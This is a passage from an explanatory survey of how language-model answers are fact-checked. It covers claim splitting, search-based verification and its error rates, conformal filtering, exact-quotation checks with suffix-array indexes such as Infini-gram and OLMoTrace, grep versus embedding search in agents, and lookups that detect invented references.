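SAFE does poorly in a recent comparison with human labels. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, ran it with GPT-4o-mini on three sets of long answers, most of them general and some scientific. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. SAFE scored 53.5%, while VeriScore, another checker, scored 64.5% with the same model. SAFE also needed about 94 searches and 125 model calls per answer on the largest set. Wang and colleagues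 were testing a competitor to their own system and had to match SAFE's claims back to sentences, which could have lowered its accuracy somewhat, but this seems unlikely to explain a score so close to chance.

### What goes wrong when a model splits a text

Some of these errors happen before any search. Magomere and colleagues split the same texts in several ways and compared how well checkers did with each. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

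| Splitting method | Claims per text | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, which decides whether to split at all | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Distill and Align | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |

The comparison is rough because DyDecomp ran with its own checker, and Magomere and colleagues took some of the scores for the FActScore and VeriScore prompts from Hu, Long and Wang (2025), who had used a similar set-up. The number of claims therefore can't account for all of the differences, but there are good reasons to expect both extremes to do badly. Very fine splitting produces trivial claims, such as that 12 February 2025 is a date, and repeats the same information in several forms. It also gives the checker more chances to reject a true claim. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, its errors are independent, and a text passes only if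 all its claims do, then an entirely true text passes 66% of the time with 8 claims (0.95⁸) but only 31% of the time with 23.

Splitting an answer into claims that are too large makes it easier to miss false statements mixed in with true ones. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, DyDecomp and its checker correctly identified 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search on a large claim is less likely to find the evidence against one detail in it.

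Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the words that made them true or searchable. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran et al., 2025) gives the example "Headaches are a common side effect of this treatment", which is useless as a search query unless it names the treatment. Dropping a qualifier is worse, because the claim still looks complete. FactSearch flagged a statement by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that vaccines produce better immunity than natural infection, on the grounds that this is often true but depends on the disease and the vaccine. If an answer had included the word "often" and the splitter had removed it, the checker would have flagged an error introduced by its own splitter.

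Omitted claims are harder to notice because they never receive a verdict, and a reader may assume they passed the check. Choi and colleagues require that the claims together contain everything in the original text, without overlapping. Many systems fall well short of this. With GPT-4o-mini, the checker FastFact gave verdicts on only 44% of the sentences that needed one, averaged over Wang and colleagues' three test sets. VeriScore covered 74% and ElementCheck 81%.

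Magomere and colleagues' method trains a small Llama model, with 8 billion weights, to get better at splitting sentences into claims. For each sentence, the model picks out the parts that evidence could confirm or refute, resolves the references, identifies how the parts are linked, and then writes the claims. It first learns by imitating examples from a Llama model fifty times its size. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct formatting, for claims that lead the checker to the right verdict, and for satisfying a checklist of qualities such as keeping all the necessary qualifiers. When the rewards covered only formatting and verdicts, the model learned to split less and did worse on a dataset it had not trained on. With the complete method, it scored 71.8%, slightly above the 71.1% of the large model it had imitated.

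ElementCheck instead avoids splitting sentences where it can. For each sentence, it draws a graph that links two entities if the sentence states a fact connecting them. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the checker judges the sentence whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, using the full sentence as context. If any link is contradicted, the whole sentence counts as contradicted. The checker combines links that lack enough evidence, with their context, into a new claim and runs a new search on it.

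On 2,468 sentences that all three systems covered, ElementCheck scored 57.1% at sorting sentences into supported, contradicted and undecided, compared with 51.8% for VeriScore and 48.0% for FastFact. It did no better than VeriScore at only separating supported sentences from the rest (73.8% against 74.4%), so its advantage over VeriScore was mostly in distinguishing contradiction from a lack of evidence. That distinction is useful because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an undecided one may only need another search.

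### When the search misses the evidence

Boonsanong and colleagues traced 30 wrong verdicts by their system to their causes. Retrieval failures caused 16, either because the search engine found nothing relevant or because the website blocked the program that fetches its pages. Bad claims caused 8, and misjudged evidence caused 6.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) measures the effect of retrieval by giving the same model either search results or the evidence that the dataset's creators had selected. On 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, the model gave the right verdict on 24 after one search and on 55 with the selected evidence. On 55 claims about climate, the numbers were 33 and 39. Retrieval was clearly the main limit on AVeriTeC, but the model still got 16 of the climate claims wrong with the selected evidence.

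Many checkers read only search snippets, the line or two that a search engine shows under each result. The engine selects snippets that resemble the query, so the sentence that confirms or refutes the claim may be elsewhere on the page. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. A snippet that mentions Hacker, the league and an award could easily cut off before the word "Week".

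Some errors don't show in any snippet. PerplexityAI also listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. A checker has to read both pages in full to learn this, and even then it has found only a lack of support for the claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, and 7 were of this kind.

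In Wang and colleagues' tests, giving the checker more text made it worse at identifying unsupported sentences. With a single search, ElementCheck identified 16% of them using ten snippets, 11% using twenty snippets and 9% using passages from the full pages. Wang and colleagues blame the irrelevant text that comes with the additional evidence. Adding a second search, in which the checker rewrote the undecided part of a sentence as a claim and searched for that, raised the share to 52%.

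Boonsanong and colleagues, on the other hand, found that more evidence helped. A possible reason is that their system judges each piece of evidence separately and then combines the verdicts, so an irrelevant page can't distract the model from a relevant one. The way they picked passages out of web pages mattered even more. A method that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim gave an F1 score of 0.46 on text by ChatGPT. The best embedding search, which compares numerical representations of meaning, gave 0.84. A page can confirm a claim in completely different words. (Quotations are another matter, since there the exact words are what needs checking.)

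The wording of the query also affects the results. Searching for "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn" favours pages that contain that mistake. FactSearch writes two queries for each claim to reduce this bias and sends them to five search engines.

### When to check, and when to stop

A system can check a text after writing it or while writing it. In *RARR* (2022), a prompted model uses Google Search to research the claims in a finished text, then revises the text. In *CRITIC* (2023), the model drafts an answer, then repeatedly uses tools to criticise it and rewrites it until it judges the answer correct or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

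FLARE, the method in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), checks an answer while the model is writing it. The model drafts its next sentence, and if the draft contains tokens the model gave a low probability, the system uses the draft as a search query and has the model rewrite the sentence with the retrieved documents. Self-RAG, also from 2023, trains a model to check its answer by generating special tokens. Some of these tokens trigger a retrieval, and others grade the retrieved passage and the sentence the model wrote from it.

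Checking claims while the model is writing stops a false sentence from leading to others. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning, and they suspect that earlier errors are part of the cause. But FLARE searches only when the model is uncertain, so it misses mistakes the model makes with confidence. Checking afterwards can cover every claim, however confident the model was, and it works on text from any source. It can also use the whole answer, which is necessary for noticing that a "because" no longer makes sense after a correction. For factual reports, checking afterwards seems safer, though it makes the reader wait.

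Each claim also needs some limit on searching. SAFE runs a fixed number of searches per claim, however easy or hard the claim is. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model decide after each step. Given a claim c, the evidence so far E and its own knowledge k, the model either answers or writes another query:

f(c, E, k) = a verdict if the model is confident, and a new query if not

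The set of evidence, E, starts empty, so the model may give a verdict without searching. If it reaches a maximum number of searches, it must decide on the evidence it has. Xie and colleagues report slightly better results than other checkers, with model costs 7.6 times lower and search costs 16.5 times lower on average. They also found that models tended to repeat nearly the same query. Stopping when two queries or results in a row were nearly identical cut search costs by a third without reducing accuracy.

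Much of the saving comes from claims that the model judges itself, without looking them up. Xie and colleagues also tried a version that requires at least one search, which is better for anyone who wants every verdict to rest on an outside source.

Adaptive searching has not always helped. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested an agent modelled on FIRE, which asked for a second search on about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims. It got 30 of the 63 right, up from 24. On the climate claims it fell from 33 to 31 of 55, which could easily be chance. The second search also returned eight passages, compared with three for the first, so some of the gain on AVeriTeC may come from the extra text.

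### What the error rates add up to

Suppose an answer contains 100 claims and 10 are false. (Xie and colleagues cite an estimate of 5% to 10% false claims for GPT-4 and Llama 2 on questions about the world.) Suppose also that a checker flags 85% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones.

- It flags 8.5 false claims on average (0.85 × 10) and 4.5 true ones (0.05 × 90), 13 in all.
- It accepts the other 87, of which 1.5 are false. That is 1.7%.

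Deleting every claim the checker flags cuts the share of false claims from 10% to 1.7%, but it also removes 4.5 true claims out of every 100, because about a third of the flags are wrong. The flags become less reliable when the writer is more accurate. If only one claim in 100 is false, the same checker flags 0.85 false claims and 4.95 true ones, so about six flags in seven are wrong.

Published results provide measured rates for the same calculation, though extracting them takes some work. In Fang and Mackenzie's test on 50 answers, FactSearch judged 91.1% of the claims correctly using GPT-4. FacTool, a 2023 checker that also used GPT-4, had scored 84.1%, and GPT-4 without search had scored at most 79.8%. In the version of this dataset that Xie and colleagues describe, 177 of the 233 claims are true, so accepting every claim would score 76%.

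Fang and Mackenzie report large gains in recall, but they define recall as the share of true claims that the checker accepts. Combined with their accuracy and precision, it implies that FactSearch caught about 75% of the false claims, compared with 80% for FacTool. FactSearch's higher accuracy came from fewer false alarms, 4.5% against 15%. (With GPT-5.2, FactSearch's accuracy rose to 92.7%, but those figures imply a much smaller share of false claims, which makes the two runs hard to compare.)

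The next table applies each checker's rates to 100 claims of which 10 are false.

| Checker | False claims flagged (of 10) | True claims flagged (of 90) | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1.7% |
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.5% |
| FactSearch with GPT-4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 2.8% |
| FIRE with GPT-4o-mini | 7.4 | 14.4 | 3.3% |
| ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini | 5.6 | 12.1 | 5.3% |

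The last two rows come from other datasets, so the table doesn't rank the systems. ElementCheck had the hardest task, since it also had to flag sentences that lacked enough evidence. Even so, the example's 85% looks optimistic for these systems. A stronger model doesn't necessarily improve the results much. In FIRE, OpenAI's o1-preview caught 75% of the false claims and GPT-4o-mini caught 74%, though o1-preview cost 766 times as much.

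These calculations assume that a false claim is equally likely to be caught whatever caused the error. Suppose instead that 4 of the 10 false claims rest on mistakes that the checker shares, and that it accepts all 4. It flags 85% of the other six, or 5.1, so 4.9 of the claims it accepts are false, which is 5.4% instead of 1.7%. A second pass over the accepted claims would leave about 0.2 false ones if errors were independent. With the shared mistakes, it leaves 4.1, and further passes cannot bring the number below 4.

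Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge facts from its own biographies without retrieving anything. It accepted 90.1% of them, although humans found support for only 58.3%. Even if it accepted every supported fact, the other 31.8 points were unsupported facts, so it accepted at least three quarters of the unsupported ones. ChatGPT may say "true" too readily, but that alone doesn't seem to explain its scores for the other systems. It accepted 82.1% of the facts from InstructGPT, an earlier model from the same company, and only 74.8% of those from PerplexityAI, a search-based system whose facts were the most accurate of the three.

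With Wikipedia passages in the context, the share of its own facts that ChatGPT accepted fell to 65.1%, much closer to the human figure. The passages corrected most of the shared error, but they can't correct all of it, because the model still decides which claims to extract, what to search for and how to read an ambiguous passage.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Some checkers give each claim a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a threshold below which claims are deleted. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing such thresholds from labelled examples, with a guarantee about how often the result will be wrong. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies it to answers that a model writes after up to three rounds of retrieval.

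They score a claim c in an answer to question x by comparing both with every retrieved document d:

R(c) = the largest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all d, or 0 if that is negative

where sim measures closeness of meaning. A claim scores highly if some document is close to both the question and the claim. Calibration then takes three steps:

1. Collect n answers and label every claim in them as supported or not.
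2. For each answer i, find Sᵢ, the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims. If the supported claims in an answer score 0.82, 0.74 and 0.55, and an unsupported one scores 0.61, then Sᵢ lies just above 0.61. The claim at 0.55 would be lost with it.
3. Sort the n values of Sᵢ and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate.

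The system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below the chosen threshold. If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that every order of the answers is equally likely, then all the remaining claims have support with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the new answer's S is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. Rehman and Yeh calibrate on 30 answers. For α = 0.10, the threshold is the 28th lowest of the 30 S values, and the new value is at or below it with probability at least 28/31, or 90.3%.

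The observed rates matched the targets closely. Without filtering, 55.6% to 76.0% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With a target of 95%, 95.8% to 97.2% were. But an empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. At the 95% target, the system kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on a set of real search queries, only about one answer in ten had any claims left, and only 72% of those answers were fully supported. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers all answers together, including the empty ones, but someone reading a non-empty answer would probably expect a 95% chance that it was fully supported.

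These losses are partly due to the small calibration set. With 30 answers and a target of 95%, the formula selects the 30th value, so the worst answer alone sets the threshold. The score probably contributes too, since it measures resemblance rather than truth. The claim that somebody was born on 3 July resembles a page that gives an October birthday almost as closely as the correct claim does. A false claim with a high score raises the threshold, and many true claims then fall below it.

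The guarantee also depends on users asking the same kinds of questions as those in the calibration set, and on correct labels. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the answers also labelled their claims. It had the reference answer and the retrieved documents when labelling, which should have exposed many of its mistakes. But any false claims it still accepted would have made the threshold too low, and the error would not show up in the measured success rate, which relies on the same labels.

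## What can a search for exact words show?

Verbatim search returns a passage only if it contains the exact string. It is therefore a better test of quotations, where one wrong word matters, than a score for closeness of meaning. Ctrl+F in a browser and ReAct's lookup action both search verbatim. Programmers and agents often use grep, a Unix command that prints every line of a file containing a given string or pattern.

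### One altered quotation, three searches

Gloo, a company whose software answers questions from a publisher's own documents, uses a fictional ministry as the example in its documentation. One of the ministry's documents contains the sentence "We never claim more certainty than the evidence warrants". If a model quoted this with "rarely" in place of "never", it would turn a statement of principle into an admission that the ministry sometimes claims too much certainty.

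Embedding search turns the quotation and every passage into vectors (long lists of numbers) and ranks the passages by the angle between the vectors:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is a passage's vector, and the result is 1 when they point the same way. The genuine sentence shares eight of its nine words with the altered one, so its passage would very probably come first. A model or a person reading that passage would see the right organisation, the right subject and nearly the right words, and can easily take this as confirmation. Embedding search would have returned something even if the ministry had never written anything like it, because some passage is always the nearest.

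Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25, is

score = Σ idf(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The sum runs over the words w in the query, and f is the number of times w occurs in the document. The weight idf(w) is larger for words that few documents contain. The constant k limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b sets the penalty for long documents. Word order doesn't affect the score. The altered quotation loses only the contribution of "rarely", so the genuine sentence would probably come first here too.

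A verbatim search correctly returns nothing, because the ministry never wrote that sentence. But the empty result doesn't show what is wrong with the quotation. A second search for "claim more certainty than the evidence warrants" finds the passage, where the phrase comes right after the word "never".

### Checking a quotation step by step

Simply searching for the quoted string would reject many genuine quotations over a line break or a curly quotation mark. The procedure below follows Gloo's documentation, except that it treats ellipses more strictly and returns the surrounding text:

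1. Confirm that retrieval returned some source text. If it didn't, report that and stop.
2. Find the quotations in the answer by pairing each opening mark with a closing mark of the same kind. Skip any quotation shorter than 12 characters.
3. Normalise the quotation and the sources. Reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, make curly quotation marks straight, and remove punctuation from the ends of the quotation.
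4. Split the quotation at any ellipsis.
5. Search each source separately. The quotation passes if a single source contains all the pieces in the right order.
6. Return the source, the position and the surrounding text, including whatever the ellipsis left out.
7. If no source matches, retrieve more sources and try once more, then report that the quotation was not found.

Without the first step, an answer based on no sources would appear as a long list of failed quotations. In a small test on five documents, Gloo found that such answers were about four times as common as answers with an unverified quotation or title.

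The 12-character minimum exists because a single quoted word proves very little. Removing punctuation from the ends matters because American writers, and models, put the sentence's full stop inside the quotation marks. Gloo's example is a real course title that fails the check because of one full stop. (Checking whether a cited publication exists needs a different kind of lookup, in bibliographic records.)

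Gloo's instruction is to strip ellipses from quotations. Taken literally, this works only for an ellipsis at the beginning or end. Stripping one from the middle joins words that are not next to each other in the source, so a search for the exact words fails. Splitting the quotation at the ellipsis and searching for each part solves this, but the omitted words can include a "not", so the reader still needs to see them.

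Searching each source separately catches quotations stitched together from different documents. If a checker joins all its sources into one text, half a sentence from one document and half from another can pass as a single quotation. But if the checker has only excerpts, searching them separately will reject a genuine quotation that runs across two excerpts of the same document.

The check also can't distinguish an assertion from a denial. If an answer correctly states that a series has no episode called "The Mercy Seat", the checker flags the title because it is in quotation marks and appears in none of the sources. Timing is another problem, because many chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it. An invented quotation then reaches the reader before any check can run, so Gloo recommends holding the answer back.

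### What a match proves, and what a failure proves

A match proves that the quoted words appear in the source in the same order, but not that they are true, that the quotation is fair to its context, or that it supports the claim next to it.

Context is the easiest of these to lose. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds documents in a model's training data containing the same words as the model's answer. Suppose a model reports that the tool retrieves "supporting evidence or citations for the LM output" (LM stands for language model). The quotation is exact and passes every step above, but it comes from a sentence warning that the documents should *not* be interpreted that way. A checker that returns only "found" would approve the claim, so it helps to return the whole sentence, which includes the warning.

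A quotation can also be accurate and fair without supporting the claim. The answer about Jupiter and Saturn gave both densities correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Quoting the densities word for word from an encyclopedia would have made the answer look better supported, but its conclusion would still have been wrong.

A failed match has several innocent explanations:

- **Paraphrase.** The source contains the same fact in other words.
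- **Translation.** An English quotation from a French speech won't be in the French transcript, and two translators seldom choose exactly the same words.
- **Spelling variants.** The source has "colour" or "Dvořák" and the quotation has "color" or "Dvorak".
- **Scanning errors.** Software that reads scanned pages can turn "modern" into "modem".
- **Missing documents.** The source isn't in the collection, or the search tool returned only part of it.

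How much a failed search proves therefore depends on what the checker searched. If a quotation is missing from a clean copy of the complete speech in the original language, it is almost certainly wrong, but its absence from a few search snippets is very weak evidence of an error. As with flagged claims, false alarms can outnumber real errors, so "not found" is a safer verdict than "fabricated".

### Finding a string among trillions of tokens

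A program like grep reads the whole text from beginning to end, which is fine for a book but far too slow for the trillions of tokens that language models train on. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a suffix array, a list of all the positions in a text, sorted by the text that begins at each one.

Their toy example is the string "aabaca". A suffix is whatever runs from one position to the end, so this string has six:

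| Rank | Suffix in alphabetical order | Starts at position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the last column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. To find "ac", a program starts near the middle, at rank 3. The suffix there, "abaca", comes before "ac" alphabetically, so any match must be further down. The suffix at rank 5, "baca", comes after "ac", so any match must be further up. That leaves rank 4, whose suffix begins with "ac" and starts at position 4 in the string. Suffixes that begin with the same letters are always next to each other, so the program can count matches by finding the first and the last. The suffixes that begin with "a" occupy ranks 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times in the string.

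Each comparison halves the remaining list, so about 43 comparisons are enough to narrow five trillion entries to one. Search time is proportional to L + log N, where L is the length of the string and N is the length of the corpus.

Infini-gram does this with tokens instead of letters. Liu and colleagues indexed four public corpora with a total of five trillion tokens. Each token takes up 2 bytes for the text and 5 for its entry in the suffix array, so the full index takes up about 35 terabytes, which can stay on disk during a search. Counting the occurrences of a string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average, and building the index for that corpus took two days on one machine. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes a later version that needs a twelfth of the storage and covers 83 terabytes of text.

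In a collection this large, a short match provides almost no evidence of where a phrase came from. Liu and colleagues took documents that were not in a corpus of 360 billion tokens and, at each token, measured the longest run of text just before it that also occurred in the corpus. The median length was six tokens. New writing consists largely of short phrases that somebody has used before. A 12-character minimum may be reasonable for a handful of documents, but a search of the whole web needs a much longer one.

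### OLMoTrace and the model's own training data

OLMoTrace applies this index to the answers of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of the models it supports, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer such stretch.
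2. Keep the most distinctive ones, at a rate of one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the question and answer together as the query.

The tool keeps the first step fast by running just one search for each starting position instead of testing every possible stretch. One search is enough because even a failed search locates the longest match. In the toy example, a search for "abc" ends between "abaca" and "aca", where "abc" would fall in alphabetical order. The suffix that shares the longest beginning with "abc" must be one of those two neighbours. Here it is "abaca", so the longest match is "ab". For the second step, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products,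 which tend to be long or to contain rare words. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues suggest fact checking as one use of OLMoTrace. In their example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlights the words and shows training documents that contain them. For most documents, the user can also find the address of the original web page.

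An exact match is weaker evidence for a claim than it looks. If the model learned the sentence from the matching page, the page and the answer are a single source. A popular falsehood will also get plenty of matches. The search finds only documents that contain the model's wording, so it will miss a page that gives a different year for the Space Needle. The user learns only where the words may have come from, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the matching documents caused the output.

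The page can still be good evidence if it belongs to a reliable encyclopedia. To confirm the date independently, the reader needs a source that got it some other way.

Models usually rephrase what they learned, so the absence of a match doesn't show that the model invented something. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each renamed variable interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

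### Exact words or meaning? The comparisons of 2026

Several papers from 2026 compare these kinds of search inside agents. They measure how often an agent answers questions correctly, which is more relevant to finding evidence than to checking quotations.

In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about facts scattered through long chat histories. The agents used either grep or embedding search, in ten combinations of model and harness. When the harness put the search results directly into the context, grep scored higher in all ten. The margin ranged from 1.7 points, or two questions, to 23.3 points (86.2% against 62.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Sen and colleagues suggest that grep did better because the answers often depend on exact dates, counts and phrases.

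When the harness saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten comparisons. With grep, GPT-5.4's score in OpenAI's Codex harness fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search itself was the same.

There are reasons to be cautious even about the ten out of ten. In Sen and colleagues' own harness, agents began each question with 15 passages from an embedding search, apparently even when grep was their only tool. A second experiment varied the amount of irrelevant chat and included the full histories again, but this time grep won only four of nine combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored 94.0% with grep, up from 76.7% in the first experiment under what seem to be the same conditions. Differences that large between two runs make the smaller margins hard to trust.

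Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, ran all 500 LongMemEval questions through their own memory system, which also organises the chats into a timeline and a graph of people and events. It scored 95.2% with embeddings and keyword search together, 94.0% with embeddings alone and 93.6% with grep alone. Embeddings alone beat grep by two questions, and they ran each version only once. On this evidence, the choice of search tool mattered very little, at least in a system that had already organised the chats.

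Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GrepSeek*, tested exact search on a much larger collection, 21 million passages from Wikipedia. They trained a model with 9 billion weights to search it with shell commands. The model typically searches for one string and then filters the results for another, which works well for telling apart two people with similar names. To create training examples, one model worked backwards from the correct answer to the documents that support it, but could not use the answer as a search term. They trained the search model on these examples first, and then with reinforcement learning.

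GrepSeek averaged 52.3% on eight question sets, one of which has its own document collection. Search-R1, the search agent trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 49.5% with its best embedding model. GrepSeek did particularly well on questions that need several documents, scoring 51.8% against 43.0% on one set. It did worse on PopQA (48.6% against 51.0%), where accents in names can prevent exact matches. Its results also come in file order, so a passing mention may appear before the page that answers the question. The training matters at least as much as the tool, because GrepSeek averaged only 32.4% without the supervised examples.

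Scanning all 14 gigabytes took 5.4 seconds per search. Salemi and colleagues cut this to 0.07 seconds with an index that lists the documents containing each word, plus a suffix array over the vocabulary so that a search for "16" also finds "2016". Answers still took 7.9 seconds, compared with 6.1 using embeddings, mostly because the model wrote more.

LogicalRAG lets a model combine keywords and exact phrases with AND, OR and NOT, and ranks the matches with BM25. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a hybrid of BM25 and embeddings. The two scored almost the same when searching all of Wikipedia (71.7% and 71.6%), but the hybrid scored higher on smaller collections (80.7% to 78.4%). Building the full Wikipedia index took 1.3 hours for LogicalRAG and 52 hours for the hybrid. A small model with 4 billion weights did about three points worse with LogicalRAG,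 presumably because it was worse at choosing search terms.

| Comparison | Exact or keyword search | Embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 in their own harness | 93.1% | 83.6% | – |
| Zhu and Wu, grep against embeddings | 93.6% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Salemi and colleagues, average of eight sets | 52.3% | 49.5% | – |
| Zeng and colleagues, all of Wikipedia | 71.7% | – | 71.6% |

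Another of Zeng and colleagues' tests is the most useful for fact checking. They removed the passages that contained the evidence for 1,200 questions, so that the right response was usually to decline. The model gave wrong, unsupported answers to 12.8% of the questions with the hybrid search and 8.3% with LogicalRAG. They say this is because repeated empty results from an exact-word search are a strong sign that the evidence isn't there, while embedding search keeps returning passages about something similar.

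Exact search works better for quotations, names, dates and codes, and for telling similar things apart. It fails when the searcher can't guess the words on the page. Embedding search handles paraphrases and variant spellings, and it requires less of the model. Keyword ranking is useful when a search has thousands of matches and the agent can read only ten. A fact checker can use embeddings to find the right page and then search that page for the exact words, which would have caught the altered quotation from the ministry.

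### Models that answer with quotations

A system can also require quotations from the start. GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), wrote its quotations in a special syntax that let a program ensure they were verbatim. Human raters judged whether each quotation supported the answer, and a second model learned from their ratings to score new answers. If no answer scored well enough, GopherCite could decline to answer.

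GopherCite's model still wrote out the quotations itself. It is more reliable to have the model point to a passage and software copy it. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this method under the name Deterministic Quoting, and notes that building it used to require complex code.

Some AI companies now offer it as a standard feature. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a developer supplies documents along with a question. According to Anthropic, the software splits the documents into sentences by default, and the model marks its citations in a fixed format. The software then converts each mark into the quoted text and its location, which is a range of characters in a plain text file or of pages in a PDF. Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. The software supplies the quoted text, just as the harness writes the observation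 in the ReAct loop.

The guarantee covers only the quotation. The model still writes the sentence that the citation is supposed to support, and it may have picked the wrong passage. Quoting whole sentences prevents some distortion. For example, the quotation about "supporting evidence or citations" would include the "not" that precedes those words, but a qualification in the previous sentence could still be lost.

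Zhu and Wu make a stronger claim for a similar rule in their memory system, writing that it makes fabrication "structurally excluded". An answer may cite only items that the model opened, and at least one of those items must support each claim. But the software can enforce only the first condition, because the model judges whether an item supports a claim and can be wrong.

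## How well do lookups catch invented references?

References are easier to check than most claims, which require someone to read the evidence and judge whether it supports the claim. Careful readers sometimes disagree on that judgment. A cited paper either exists or it doesn't, and public databases list most of the papers that do, so researchers can measure fairly directly how often models invent references and how often checkers catch them.

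### Scoring a match

Zhao, Tang and Qian describe a typical lookup in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026):

1. Split the reference into title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication.
2. If there is a DOI, look it up in Crossref, a registry of DOIs.
3. Search Crossref and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for the title, and take up to five candidates from each.
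4. Score how closely each candidate resembles the reference.
5. Compare the best score with two thresholds.

The score is

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap between the authors' surnames and v is the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. The year score, y, is 1 for the right year, 0.5 for one year off and 0 otherwise. A reference that scores at least 0.85 counts as existing and one below 0.60 as fabricated. Anything in between is "unresolved".

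The two references in the table below come from *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), an audit by GPTZero, which sells detection software. *MuSR* is a real paper from ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. "Deep paraphrase identification", supposedly from EMNLP 2014, a language processing conference, does not exist. For the invented paper, we assume in the table that the closest real title has a similarity of 0.7 and that the authors are different.

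| Reference | t | a | y | v | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MuSR*, with the year off by one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.925 | Existing |
| *MuSR*, with the year off by three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | Existing |
| *MuSR* as a NeurIPS paper cited it, with the wrong year, conference and some authors | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.825 | Unresolved |
| Invented paper, if the closest real one has the same year and venue | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | Unresolved |
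| Invented paper, if the closest real one has a different year and venue | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | Fabricated |

With this formula, a wrong year alone can't make a reference fail, which is sensible because many papers appear as preprints a year or more before publication. An invented paper can't pass unless some of its authors match, because the other three parts add up to at most 0.80. But it can easily get a middling score, especially if its title is short. The title measure, token-set ratio, ignores word order and in its usual form gives a perfect score when one title contains every word of the other.

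When Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 references by hand, 31 of the 32 labelled "existing" were real, and 29 of the 33 labelled "fabricated" were fabricated. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unresolved after the manual search.

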